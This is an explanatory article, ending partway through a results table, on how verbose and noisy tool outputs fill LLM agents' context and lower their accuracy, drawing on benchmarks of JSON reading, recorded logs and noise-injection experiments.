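# Noisy and Verbose Tool Outputs as a Cause of Failure in LLM Agents

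## How tool outputs fill an agent's context

An LLM agent is a large language model that works in a loop of reasoning about a task, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding on the next step. The tool might be a web search, an airline's booking system, a film database or a computer's command line. Its output is text, such as a page of search results, a file, a log or a record in JSON (a common format of named fields). An agent depends on tool outputs for most of what it learns after the user's first message, but they are often far longer than the task requires, and most agents keep each one in the model's context until the run ends. Researchers have linked this buildup to several kinds of failure, from picking the wrong item to running out of context space.

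### The agent loop

A language model retains nothing between calls. The software around it, called the harness, must therefore send all the text the model should take into account with each request for a next step. This text is the context. Engineers measure its length in tokens, the units of text a model reads, each about four characters of English.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from fixed instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole, longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user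 instead of requesting another call, which can take hundreds of calls.

Everything in an agent's context stays there until the context gets too long and the harness shortens it. Before then, a file that the agent opened at step 2 and found useless is still part of what the model reads at step 19. Harnesses usually shorten the context by compaction, which replaces earlier parts with a shorter version such as a summary.

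### How fast the context grows

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, write the length of the context as a simple sum. Their version leaves out the fixed prompt. With the prompt included, it is:

> context after *t* calls ≈ fixed prompt + the sum, over calls 1 to *t*, of (reasoning + call + output)

An agent's fixed prompt, which includes its instructions and tool descriptions, can be large. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, counted about 12,800 tokens of this text in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 11,400 in Codex, compared with 240 in a bare harness with a single shell tool. But the fixed prompt stays the same size throughout the run, while the total length of the tool outputs grows with every call.

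The amount of text the model reads over the whole run is a different and much larger quantity. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, define it as the context length at each step, added up over all steps. If every step adds the same number of tokens, a run of *T* calls reads:

> *T* × fixed prompt + (tokens added per step) × *T*(*T* − 1)/2

Both columns describe a hypothetical run of 20 tool calls, with a 5,000-token prompt and 300 tokens per step for reasoning and the tool call. They differ only in the length of the tool outputs.

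| | 500-token outputs | 8,000-token outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Context after 1 call | 5,800 | 13,300 |
| Context after 5 calls | 9,000 | 46,500 |
| Context after 10 calls | 13,000 | 88,000 |
| Context after 20 calls | 21,000 | 171,000 |
| Tokens read over the 20 calls | 252,000 | 1,677,000 |

The model reads only the prompt on its first call, but by its twentieth it reads the prompt plus 19 earlier steps, or 20,200 tokens with short outputs and 162,700 with long ones. (Writing a final answer afterwards means reading 21,000 or 171,000 tokens.) Early outputs add the most to the total because the model rereads them on every later call. It reads an 8,000-token output from the first call on each of the next 19 calls, which adds 152,000 tokens. Tool outputs make up 91 percent of all tokens read in the long-output run and 38 percent in the short-output run.

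The total includes a term that grows with the square of the number of calls, so doubling the long-output run to 40 calls roughly quadruples the tokens read, to 6,674,000. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth in the data that Codex sends. Providers lower the price of re-reading by caching, which reuses earlier computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, though that price still dominates the bill in long sessions. Caching does not shorten the context, so all of the accumulated text is still in the model's input when it chooses its next step.

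An output of 8,000 tokens is a reasonable assumption. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) reports that about a fifth of the responses it collected from APIs (interfaces through which one program requests data from another) would overflow a context of 65,000 tokens. Tool outputs also dominate the context in real agents. Liu and colleagues found that they made up 96.7 percent of a web-search agent's context by its fourth step. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that tool outputs also took the largest share of the context, and kept growing, in real users' sessions with recent models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

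A long output may be worthwhile if it saves several calls, but one that saves none adds to what the model must read at every later step. Twenty outputs of 500 tokens contain 10,000 tokens of tool text. If five calls fetched the same amount in outputs of 2,000 tokens each, the model would read 48,000 tokens in all instead of 252,000. Something similar happens in practice. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that verbose tool responses often gave higher accuracy than concise ones on questions that did not depend on the details of the tool text, because the runs took fewer turns. When Xu and colleagues let coding agents write Python scripts in place of separate shell commands, the agents solved about as many tasks with 41.6 percent fewer steps and 56.3 percent fewer tokens.

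Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* says that a longer context also makes the model less accurate, and gives two reasons. The transformer, the design behind current language models, relates every token in the context to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, or about 441 million at 21,000 tokens and 29 billion at 171,000. Models are also trained on fewer long texts than short ones. Anthropic describes the result as a gradual loss of precision in finding and connecting information. The post is an engineering team's explanation and reports no experiment of its own.

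### What the extra text consists of

A verbose output has far more text than the task needs, even if all of it is true. The extra text comes in different forms, which the example response below illustrates. *RestGPT* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the specification of a film-search service from the database TMDB. The example uses the fields in that specification, with invented films and values. Suppose a user wants to know who directed the 1998 film *Night Ferry*. The agent has to find the film's identifier to fetch the credits in a second call. Arrows mark what the agent needs.

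```
{
  "page": 1,
  "results": [
    {
      "adult": false,
      "backdrop_path": "/k3Vx9QmT7bLr2.jpg",
      "genre_ids": [18, 53],
      "id": 48213,                      <-- needed
      "original_language": "en",
      "original_title": "Night Ferry",
      "overview": "On the last crossing of the season, a
                   ticket inspector finds a passenger who
                   is on no list.",
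      "popularity": 6.214,
      "poster_path": "/p8Wd1NcY5sZa0.jpg",
      "release_date": "1998-10-02",     <-- needed
      "title": "Night Ferry",           <-- needed
      "video": false,
      "vote_average": 6.8,
      "vote_count": 143
    },
    { "id": 390577, "title": "Night Ferry",
      "release_date": "2016-03-18", ... 11 more fields },
    { "id": 48213, "title": "Night Ferry",
      "release_date": "1998-10-02", ... 11 more fields }
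  ],
  "total_pages": 1,
  "total_results": 3
}
```

Three of the record's 14 fields matter. The image paths, popularity score and genre codes are padding, which is irrelevant text that does not resemble what the agent needs. The 2016 film is a distractor, an irrelevant item that does resemble it. Its title matches exactly, and only the date shows that it is the wrong film. The last entry duplicates the first, so it adds length but no information, and it would make the answer wrong if the user had asked how many films have this title.

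These labels depend on the task rather than the text. If a user wants the best-rated *Night Ferry*, the agent needs the vote average, and the 2016 film becomes a candidate it might rightly choose. A tool's designer therefore cannot permanently delete fields just because they are useless for one task.

Prose outputs also mix useful and irrelevant information, but the two are harder to tell apart. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a web-search agent needs the name of a racing driver, Sébastien Buemi, to look up his year of birth. The search returns the name along with extensive details of the race, none of which is relevant to the next query.

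Park and colleagues estimated how much tool output agents used in software, command-line and document-search tasks. They counted a line of output as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a file path or a number. By this measure, agents used 27 percent of the tokens and used nothing from 36 percent of the outputs. The measure probably overstates the waste somewhat, because a line that leads an agent to rule out a file counts as unused if the agent never mentions it again.

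The film response is true, complete and delivered without error, which distinguishes verbosity from other tool problems. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) categorized the problems they found in logs of user interactions with agents. The tool-side categories they list are failed calls, incomplete responses, factually wrong outputs, misleading content and redundant information, meaning excessive text of little use that lengthens the context. An agent that books the wrong flight because the airline's system returned a wrong price has a different problem from one that overlooks the right flight among 200 correct entries. The distinction is least clear for misleading content, since a sponsored search result may be accurate in every detail and still lead an agent off course. Such a result counts as a distractor here.

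### Latent requirements

A latent requirement is a condition the result must meet that the user did not state outright, so the agent must infer or discover it. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example "Delete old documents to free up space." No reasonable user means to include files from active projects or files without a backup. An agent that deletes the largest old files follows the instruction literally but may destroy irreplaceable work. The agent can discover the condition, for instance by checking the backup status before it deletes anything.

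Other requirements come from the user. *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026) reports an experiment that hid half the conditions in each of 40 recruitment requests. Reading the shortened request once recovered 13.8 percent of the hidden conditions, and a short interview with a simulated user recovered 67.5 percent. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) combines both sources in shopping tasks. One task, buying a wireless charger, divides the shopper's wishes among hints in the query, a stored profile that the agent must open with a tool, and answers that the shopper gives only when asked.

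Latent requirements matter here because the clue to them often appears in a tool output. For example, a backup flag may be one of dozens of fields in a file listing. Nothing in the user's request marks the flag as important when it arrives, so a program that trims responses may remove it as padding.

### How runs go wrong

Excess text can contribute to four kinds of failure. All four can also occur when outputs are short, so a long context in a failed run is not by itself evidence that the length caused the failure.

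The agent may choose the wrong candidate. If it passes the identifier of the 2016 film to the credits service, the answer will name the wrong director even if every later step is correct. According to *AgentLongBench*, verbose responses are difficult partly because, when the answer lies in the tool text, longer responses put more distractors around the relevant field.

An agent may miss a requirement even after retrieving it. Nearly every model that Du and colleagues tested opened the shopper's profile, yet GPT-5.4 met 88.1 percent of the conditions in the query and only 69.8 percent of those in the profile. Long outputs may not be the cause of this gap, because the profile also differs from the query in other ways.

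Song and colleagues saw their planning module lose track of its objective after several rounds and stop before finishing the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) suggests that much of what looks like forgetting in a long context comes from having to get many dependent steps right in a row, rather than from the accumulated text. The study ran tasks with 2 to 32 dependent steps, using natural, padded and compressed contexts. With the natural context, the odds of success fell by about a third each time the number of steps doubled. Padding lowered success overall but did not make it fall any faster with more steps, and compression made the fall steeper.

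Finally, the agent can **exhaust the context**. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including its own output, as Bolin notes. The largest windows now hold about a million tokens. In the worked example, a run with 8,000-token outputs would fill such a window after 119 calls, and a run with 500-token outputs after 1,243. The harness must then drop, shorten or summarise part of the context, and may remove the plan or an unnoticed requirement.

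### Early warnings

Song and colleagues wrote in June 2023, soon after people began connecting language models to ordinary web services, that these services return "much redundant information". One response in their paper ran to 694 lines. Their system had the model write a short program to extract the needed values. When the model read the JSON responses directly, success fell from 75 to 46 percent on 100 film tasks and from 72.7 to 47.3 percent on 57 music tasks. The model, text-davinci-003, is long obsolete, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the responses' length from that of their complicated structure.

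*ProTIP* (Anantha, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, December 2023) connected verbose tool outputs to problems in planning. The researchers, who worked at Apple, trained a small model to pick the next tool in a multi-step plan, with the history of earlier steps in its prompt. The model's context window held 2,048 tokens, and about 12 percent of the test inputs exceeded it. The researchers observed that the history contained verbose outputs of little value for the next choice, such as weather reports with latitude, longitude and time of last update. They warned that keeping these outputs made truncation worse, which harmed both learning and plan generation. Close to the limit, the model sometimes produced an empty plan, which accounted for 3 to 5 percent of the errors.

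In the same experiments, including the history raised the share of correctly chosen tools from 19.8 to 36.5 percent, and from 46.6 to 80.3 percent when the prompt listed exactly the right tools for the task. Simply discarding the history was therefore not a solution. Anantha and colleagues did not separately test the effect of trimming the tool outputs within the history, so their warning about verbosity is based on observation. They expected larger context windows to relieve most of the truncation, but doubted that size alone would be enough, citing evidence that models favour the beginning and end of a long prompt. The largest windows today hold nearly 500 times as many tokens as the small model in their experiments could read, and Anthropic still expects irrelevant text to be a problem in windows of every size.

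## Tests on one long response or one recorded log

To test how well a model reads tool output, researchers give it a finished output, ask a question whose answer is in the text and score the reply. The model doesn't have to follow a plan or call tools, so a wrong answer means that it failed to find, combine or correctly state what the output contained. Failures in a full agent run are harder to trace to reading. An agent that books the wrong flight may have misread the search results, but it may also have searched for the wrong dates, forgotten the budget or stopped too early.

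### Questions about one response

*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* applies this design to JSON. Its researchers, most of them at IBM, collected real responses from six web services covering hotels, car rental, aircraft seats, shoes and company filings. They wrote 50 question templates, used them to generate 1,298 questions and tested 15 models on these. Extraction questions ask for a single value, such as the floor area of one type of hotel room. Filtering questions ask for every entry that meets a condition, such as the hotels with free parking. Aggregation questions ask for a result computed from many entries, such as the number of shoes available in black.

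In a separate experiment, the researchers merged records into JSON objects of 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. Accuracy generally declined as the objects grew. Relative to each model's best score, the drop was 7 percent for GPT-4o and 91 percent for Mistral-large. The underlying scores cover eight of the 15 models and appear in *LongFuncEval* (2025), an earlier study by Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, an overlapping team. The table gives the share of questions that six of these eight models answered correctly at their best and worst lengths.

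| Model | Best length | Worst length | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 57% | 39% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74% | 35% | 52% |
| ToolACE-8B | 50% | 15% | 70% |
| BitAgent-8B | 50% | 6% | 88% |
| Mistral-large | 72% | 6% | 91% |

The other two models did not follow the pattern. Llama-3.1-8B did better on longer responses, apparently because it tended to answer short ones with an unrequested JSON object. A small DeepSeek model had an anomalous score at 10,000 tokens. Among the six models in the table, accuracy on short outputs poorly predicts accuracy on long ones. For example, Mistral-large slightly outscored GPT-4o at its best length but got almost everything wrong at its worst.

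GPT-4o's overall drop was small, but it lost 10 to 20 percent on questions that went beyond extraction. This may be partly because longer responses make these questions inherently harder. A model that has to name the cheapest car in 80,000 tokens of records must compare about eight times as many prices as in 10,000 tokens, and a person would also make more mistakes. The added cars are all relevant to the question, so they are not padding or distractors. Only the extraction questions test whether a model can find one record among many irrelevant ones.

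The researchers reviewed 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B by hand. Often the model had found the right field in the wrong record, for example by giving the area of a different room type. Some tool responses contained several fields with nearly the same meaning. The hotel service returned "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy" for each room, with different values in each. In another case, the model was asked where flight 1406 lands. The flight goes from Munich to Helsinki, as the first leg of a trip to Stockholm. The model answered Stockholm, which the response listed as the arrival airport of the whole trip.

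The researchers also estimated how much perfect trimming of the responses would help. They already had a program that computed each correct answer, so they cut each response down to the parts that program needed. The average length fell from 60,968 characters to 5,056, and accuracy rose by 8 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. No real system could trim this well, because the method requires the answer in advance. The trimming also reduced length, nesting and look-alike records at once, so the gain does not show which of them had caused the errors.

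All of these scores cover only the shorter responses, because the researchers left out the fifth that would overflow a 65,000-token window. About 5 percent would have overflowed even a 128,000-token window. Within one service, responses about company filings had a median length of about 90,000 characters and a maximum of nearly 5 million, or well over a million tokens. Some scientific tools return much more. *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (Labate, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that returns a grid of 2,097,152 numbers for a single molecule, which would take roughly 20 million tokens to write out.

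### Reading the answer or writing code for it

The 15 models answered the same questions in two ways. In one, they read the JSON and stated the answer. In the other, they wrote a Python function that the researchers ran on the JSON to get the answer. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for three of the models.

| Model | Method | Extraction | Filtering | Aggregation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
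| GPT-4o | reading | 91.4 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o | code | 72.6 | 63.7 | 74.1 | 70.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | reading | 94.8 | 41.9 | 59.6 | 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | code | 65.3 | 50.0 | 72.2 | 62.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | reading | 30.9 | 0.0 | 58.3 | 28.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | code | 78.3 | 60.4 | 88.6 | 75.4 |

Code gave a better overall score than reading for 12 of the 15 models. It scored higher on filtering for 14 models and on aggregation for 13, while reading scored higher on extraction for 10. This split makes sense because copying one value out of a record needs no calculation, and a program adds ways to fail, such as treating a price as a number when the service returns text beginning with "USD". Comparing 60 room rates with a limit of $112.89 is trivial for Python, whereas a model that reads the list has to make each comparison itself.

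Both methods put the full response in the prompt, so the code did not spare the model any reading in this experiment. It took over the comparing and counting. (An agent can also use code to keep a response out of its context altogether, which is a separate benefit.)

Some of the largest gaps have little to do with how well the models read. The scoring accepted only the bare answer, which is probably why gpt-oss-120b scored zero on filtering questions. One DeepSeek model's replies averaged 1,044 characters on a set of questions whose correct answers averaged 6. A program returns just the value, so it avoids this penalty. The results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are more informative, because both could clearly produce the required format on extraction questions.

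Adding a description of the JSON's structure to the prompt improved the code that nearly every model wrote. With this description, Claude Sonnet 4 did better by writing code than by reading the JSON, and gpt-oss-120b reached 83.2 percent, the highest score in the study. But gpt-oss-120b still got about one question in six wrong, on responses that fit comfortably in its context.

### Recorded logs of the same length

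An agent's context usually holds many tool outputs. *AgentLongBench* tests whether a fixed amount of text is harder for a model to read as a few long outputs or as many short ones. It uses logs of a guessing game in which a simulated player tries to identify a hidden Pokémon. In each round, the player searches a database with a tool, makes a guess and learns which attributes of the guess were right. The model under test only reads the finished log and answers a question about it.

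The tool returns results in one of two formats. If the player searches for Pokémon that meet three conditions, the concise format lists only those that meet all three. The verbose format gives a full list for each condition, and the reader has to work out the overlap. The benchmark fills logs in both formats to the same total length, so a concise log holds hundreds of rounds and a verbose log holds far fewer, much longer rounds.

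The questions also come in two kinds. Tool-response questions concern the lists, for example whether a certain Pokémon appears in the results of both round 12 and round 40, or which two names follow it. Environment-response questions concern the game's feedback, for example how many attributes the player got right in a particular round. *AgentLongBench* reports these results for GPT-4.1 on logs of 128,000 tokens:

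| Format | Question about | Adequate context length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Environment response | 2,044 tokens | 47.3% |
| Concise | Tool response | 3,041 tokens | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Environment response | 536 tokens | 68.2% |
| Verbose | Tool response | 11,440 tokens | 25.3% |

Adequate context length is the number of tokens a model must read to find and combine the evidence for one question. The researchers compute it from the log alone, without using any model's answers. The total length, by contrast, is the same in every row.

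Adequate context length helps explain why the verbose format had opposite effects on the two kinds of question. The answer to a tool-response question is in the lists, so longer lists almost quadrupled the adequate context length. Environment-response questions depend instead on the feedback between the lists. A verbose log has fewer rounds of feedback, so the adequate context length for these questions fell by about three quarters, even though most of the log was now irrelevant to them.

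A large block of irrelevant text does less damage when the model can recognise and skip it. Total context length is a poor guide to how hard a question is unless you also know where the evidence is.

The evidence is stronger for the rise than for the fall. At this length the benchmark has only 75 questions of each kind per format and setting. The fall from 36.0 to 25.3 percent amounts to eight questions and could easily be chance, while the rise from 47.3 to 68.2 percent is much less likely to be. Accuracy falls steadily across the four rows as adequate context length increases, but the questions also differ in other ways. For example, naming the two items that follow a given entry requires finding an exact position in a list, which is hard for models in any format.

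Familiar names may also inflate the scores, because a model can partly rely on what it learned about Pokémon in training. In a second version, the researchers replaced all names and attributes with arbitrary codes. On the task of finding the one Pokémon consistent with the log, GPT-4.1 scored roughly 30 to 40 percent on shorter logs with real names, but nearly every model scored close to zero with codes.

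Kate and colleagues tested how well models recall information from recorded conversations. They placed a piece of information, such as the location of an office, near the start of a conversation and asked at the end for a tool call that depended on it. The information appeared either in a user's message or in JSON returned by a tool. When it came from the user, Llama-3.1-70B made the correct call 96 percent of the time in conversations of 10,000 tokens and 99 percent at 80,000. When it came from a tool, the same model managed 38 percent and 19 percent. Three smaller models did better with the JSON than with the user's message, but their accuracy fell steeply as the conversation grew, in one case from 82 to 4 percent. The effect of length therefore depended on the form in which the information arrived, even within one model.

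### Why more text lowers accuracy

Researchers had documented that long or irrelevant input can impair language models before they studied the problem in tool outputs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes some of this earlier work. Shi and colleagues observed in 2023 that irrelevant text can distract a model and impair its reasoning, and Nelson Liu and colleagues showed in *Lost in the Middle* (2024) that models tend to miss evidence near the middle of a long input. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) cites Levy and colleagues (2024), who found that accuracy dropped quickly as the input grew, well short of the maximum length. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable with longer inputs even on simple tasks.

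The extra text may cause failures by spreading the model's attention too thin, by resembling the answer, by leaving the answer in a bad position, or simply by making the input longer.

**Attention spread over more tokens.** A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which decides how much every token in the context contributes to the next step. A head gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It does this by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose that one token is relevant, that *N* others are not, and that the relevant token's score is higher than each of the others by Δ. Then:

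> weight on the relevant token = 1 / (1 + *N* · *e*^(−Δ))

With Δ = 8, the relevant token gets a weight of about 0.75 among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, 0.23 among 10,000 and 0.04 among 80,000. Its weight falls, even though the token itself is unchanged, because each irrelevant token takes a tiny share and there are 80 times as many of them in the last case as in the first.

By the same arithmetic, a distractor could do more harm than padding. A token with a score 1 below the relevant token's gets as much weight as about 1,100 tokens with scores 8 below. Adding five such distractors to the 1,000 irrelevant tokens would cut the relevant token's weight from 0.75 to 0.31.

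This illustration does not predict any model's accuracy. Real models combine many heads over many layers, scores vary from token to token, and a model can still use a token with a low weight. Training can also widen the gap, and a Δ of about 12.4 instead of 8 would restore the weight of 0.75 among 80,000 tokens.

**Length alone.** Du, Tian and colleagues show that diluted attention cannot be the whole explanation. They inserted filler between the information and the question in short arithmetic, general-knowledge and coding problems. They also asked the models to recite the original problem, to check that they could still find it. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2 percent lower than without filler.

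The filler in that test was essays, which might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, which sets *N* to zero in the formula above and gives the relevant token the full weight. The only remaining difference from the short problem was that the model treated the question as 30,000 tokens away from the information. Llama-3.1-8B still lost 20 to 50 percentage points on the four tasks, and Mistral-7B lost 8 to 34.

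Distance does not fully explain the drop in accuracy either. When the researchers put the blank spaces at the beginning and left the information right next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral. They link their results to earlier work that attributes the problem to training, in which models see some positions in a text much more often than others.

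Both of these models are small. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on arithmetic word problems, 3 or fewer on general knowledge and coding, and none on simple sums. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the word problems. Length alone appears to do large harm in weak models and modest harm in stronger ones, which fits the gap between GPT-4o and the smaller models on long JSON responses.

**Distractors.** Stronger models are not similarly protected against text that resembles the answer. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added different kinds of irrelevant text to 11 existing tests. Random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 9.0 percent, while passages written by a language model to resemble the question lowered it by 38.3 percent. The difference was largest on questions that require combining facts from several documents. On one such test, accuracy was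 84 percent with no added text, 81 percent with a random document and 33 percent with a passage resembling the question. On competition mathematics, where the model does not need to look for the answer in a document, the passages resembling the question did slightly less harm than the random documents.

Lee and colleagues also found that the models' attention fell disproportionately on the distractors, especially when the answer was wrong. This agrees with the arithmetic above but does not prove that the attention caused the errors. The distractors may also be harder to ignore than most that an agent meets. A language model wrote each one for a particular question, whereas the wrong records in a list of flights resemble the right one only because they are all flights. However, the hand-checked errors on real JSON responses show that models also pick the right field from the wrong record when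 nobody has planted a distractor.

**Position.** In the experiment with growing JSON objects, the record containing the answer always came first and the question came after the JSON, so longer responses also put the answer further from the question. Kate and colleagues tested the effect of this distance by keeping the response at 80,000 tokens and moving the answer from the first record to as late as the eighth. Every model scored higher with the answer in the eighth record than in the first. GPT-4o's scores ranged only from 61 to 65 percent across the positions, while Mistral-large's ranged from 6 to 26 percent. Position therefore explains some of Mistral-large's drop but not most of it, since even 26 percent is far below the 72 percent it reached on shorter responses.

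The preference for later records differs from the pattern in *Lost in the Middle*, where models also use evidence well at the beginning of a text. If this preference holds for agents, it is inconvenient because search tools usually list the best match first, which in a long response is furthest from the point where the model decides what to do next.

### Newer models and what a fixed text leaves out

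Most of these results come from models that are several generations old. The tests use different questions, so it is hard to tell from them how much newer models have improved, but there are signs of progress. In *AgentLongBench*, GPT-4.1's average score fell below 30 on logs of a million tokens, while the later Grok-4.1 stayed above 50 even at two million.

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan et al., 2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.2, on logs from real agent tasks, including web browsing, software engineering and database queries. People with research experience in LLM agents wrote 12 questions about each log, covering what happened when, what an action depended on and how the state of the task had changed. The benchmark's logs average 57,000 tokens, and GPT-5.2 can take in roughly 400,000, but it answered only 72 percent of the questions correctly. This shows that a log can be hard for a model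 to use even when it fits easily in the context window. The result does not isolate the effect of length, because some of the questions would be difficult even about a short log.

An agent that gets 200 flights in a response can search again for those before noon, or open the record it is unsure about. Tests on a fixed text don't allow this, so they may exaggerate the harm. They may also understate it, because a misread value makes only one test answer wrong but can spoil every later step in an agent's run. The tests also cannot show whether a long output makes an agent lose its plan or overlook an unstated requirement, because they contain neither.

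*LongMemEval-V2* (2026) tests models on questions about past agent runs. The questions remained challenging even when models received only the logs that contained the answers. GPT-5.4-mini did better when it could inspect the logs as files, step by step, with the Codex harness than when it had to answer directly from a prompt. The logs held the same information either way, so at least some of the errors in one-pass tests probably come from having to take in everything at once.

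## Experiments that add noise to tool outputs

Researchers test how noise affects what an agent does next by running it on the same tasks with and without a program that alters the tool outputs, then comparing the scores. Questions about a finished log cannot show this effect. The tasks, tools and model stay the same, so if the score drops by more than chance would explain, the alteration caused the drop.

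Researchers use "noise" to mean failed calls, missing fields and false values as well as excess text, so an average over all types of noise is a poor measure of the harm from verbose outputs. Two large experiments scored excess text separately, and their results seem to conflict on how much it matters.

### Adding noise without making the task impossible

These experiments start with a benchmark that agents can often complete, because noise can barely lower a score that is already near zero. When the agent calls a tool, the tool runs as usual, but a program changes the output before it enters the agent's context, for example by inserting sponsored products among the search results.

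The task must remain solvable, or the experiment only confirms that agents fail at impossible tasks. This is fairly easy to ensure when researchers add text, because everything the agent needs is still there, but harder when they remove or corrupt text. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models on single calls to simulated tools. Success averaged 97.9 percent without noise and 45.5 percent with altered outputs. Altering the tool descriptions, the user's request or the tool's execution reduced success less.

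Removing evidence from the output did the most damage, lowering the models' success rate to 14.2 percent. A person who checked 60 of these outputs could recover the answer, fully or partly, from only 41, and from 7 of the 20 that had lost the most evidence. Some of the low score is therefore due to missing information rather than poor reading.

### Sponsored items among the results

*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and three universities, introduced the benchmark WildAGTEval. It simulates a voice assistant with 86 functions for tasks such as shopping, playing media and controlling home devices. The benchmark has 300 conversations that require 3,525 tool calls in total, but the researchers ran only 50 to limit the cost. They tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b.

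A language model rated how likely each kind of complication was to occur in each function, and the researchers then rewrote the code of the highest-rated functions. They added irrelevant items to the output of eight functions, mostly lookup functions. In one example, a request for Amazon's share price returns Apple's price first, marked as sponsored, and then Amazon's.

The main measure is the share of conversation turns in which the agent makes exactly the right set of calls to fulfil the request. Supporting calls, such as a search before a purchase, do not count for or against the agent. The table shows the average over the ten models for the four complications the researchers scored this way.

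| Complication | Without it | With it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant items in the results | 59.8% | 47.0% | 12.8 points |
| Unusual rules for formatting inputs | 66.3% | 58.5% | 7.8 points |
| Functions that are easy to confuse | 48.0% | 43.4% | 4.6 points |
| Advisory notices in the results | 75.3% | 73.4% | 1.9 points |

Irrelevant items did the most harm. They lowered the score by 12.8 points, which the paper's abstract reports as a 27.3 percent loss because it divides by the noisy score of 47.0. Dividing by the clean score, as most studies do, gives a loss of about 21 percent, which is the figure comparable with other experiments.

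The sample is small. Most of the scores for irrelevant items are multiples of 1/43, so they probably come from 43 turns, and the average loss is five or six turns per model. But all ten models did worse with the irrelevant items. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 68.8 to 54.5 percent, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct fell from 58.1 to 37.2 percent.

For these scores, the researchers gave each model a correct conversation history up to the call being tested. This kept the model's earlier mistakes from affecting the call, so the result isolates the effect of the noise on one decision. In a second experiment, mistakes stayed in the history and the complications accumulated. Accuracy declined by 34.3 percent on average, but that figure combines the effects of several complications and does not show how much the irrelevant items contributed.

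In one example from the paper, an agent recognises irrelevant items but still acts on them later. A user asks for ten recipes that take under 20 minutes. The search returns a list with a field that marks each entry as a search result or sponsored content. The agent leaves out the sponsored entries and offers eight recipes, with Lamb Biryani fifth and Sweet and Sour Pork seventh. When the user asks to see the fifth and seventh, the agent should fetch the records recipe34 and recipe4, but it fetches recipe32 and recipe8, which are both sponsored.

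The paper does not explain the mistake. The agent may have counted to the fifth and seventh entries in the original tool output instead of in its own list. The original output, including the sponsored entries, was still in the context, and the agent needed it to look up the identifiers. Leaving an item out of a reply does not remove it from the context, so the agent has to filter the output correctly each time it uses it.

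### Noise tuned to do harm

Wang and colleagues built AgentNoiseBench using the categories of tool problems they drew from logs of real interactions. They added noise to three kinds of task. In τ²-bench, the agent serves customers of a shop, an airline or a phone company. In VitaBench, it arranges food deliveries, visits to local businesses and travel. The third kind is questions that require combining facts from several searches. They tested 24 models and ran each task four times.

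A language model writes the noise. The researchers adjusted its instructions, θ, to make them as harmful as possible to one strong agent, OpenAI's o3:

> choose θ to maximise the fall in o3's performance, provided that the task stays solvable

Wang and colleagues then used the same instructions for every model. This treats all models alike, but the noise is worse than typical because, although its categories come from real logs, its severity comes from a search for whatever did the most damage. In a plain-language summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, they call agents "surprisingly sensitive" to realistic disruptions. The experiment supports this claim for realistic types of disruption, but it does not estimate how much accuracy an agent would lose to ordinary noise.

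The benchmark also has a strict definition of success. The final result must be correct, and every step on the way must be consistent with the task:

> success = (result correct) × (step 1 valid) × (step 2 valid) × … × (step *T* valid)

Each factor is 1 or 0, so one invalid step makes the whole run a failure. A run therefore fails if the agent follows a false lead but reaches the right booking by luck. This strict definition could also exaggerate the effect of noise, because clean runs have no added noise to lead the agent astray. The paper describes the scores in its main table simply as task success rates, so it is unclear how much the definition affects them.

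Performance fell by 20.8 percent on average. The table shows the success rates of five models with and without noise in the tool outputs.

| Model | τ²-bench clean | τ²-bench noisy | VitaBench clean | VitaBench noisy | Search clean | Search noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-Max (reasoning) | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
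| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning) | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
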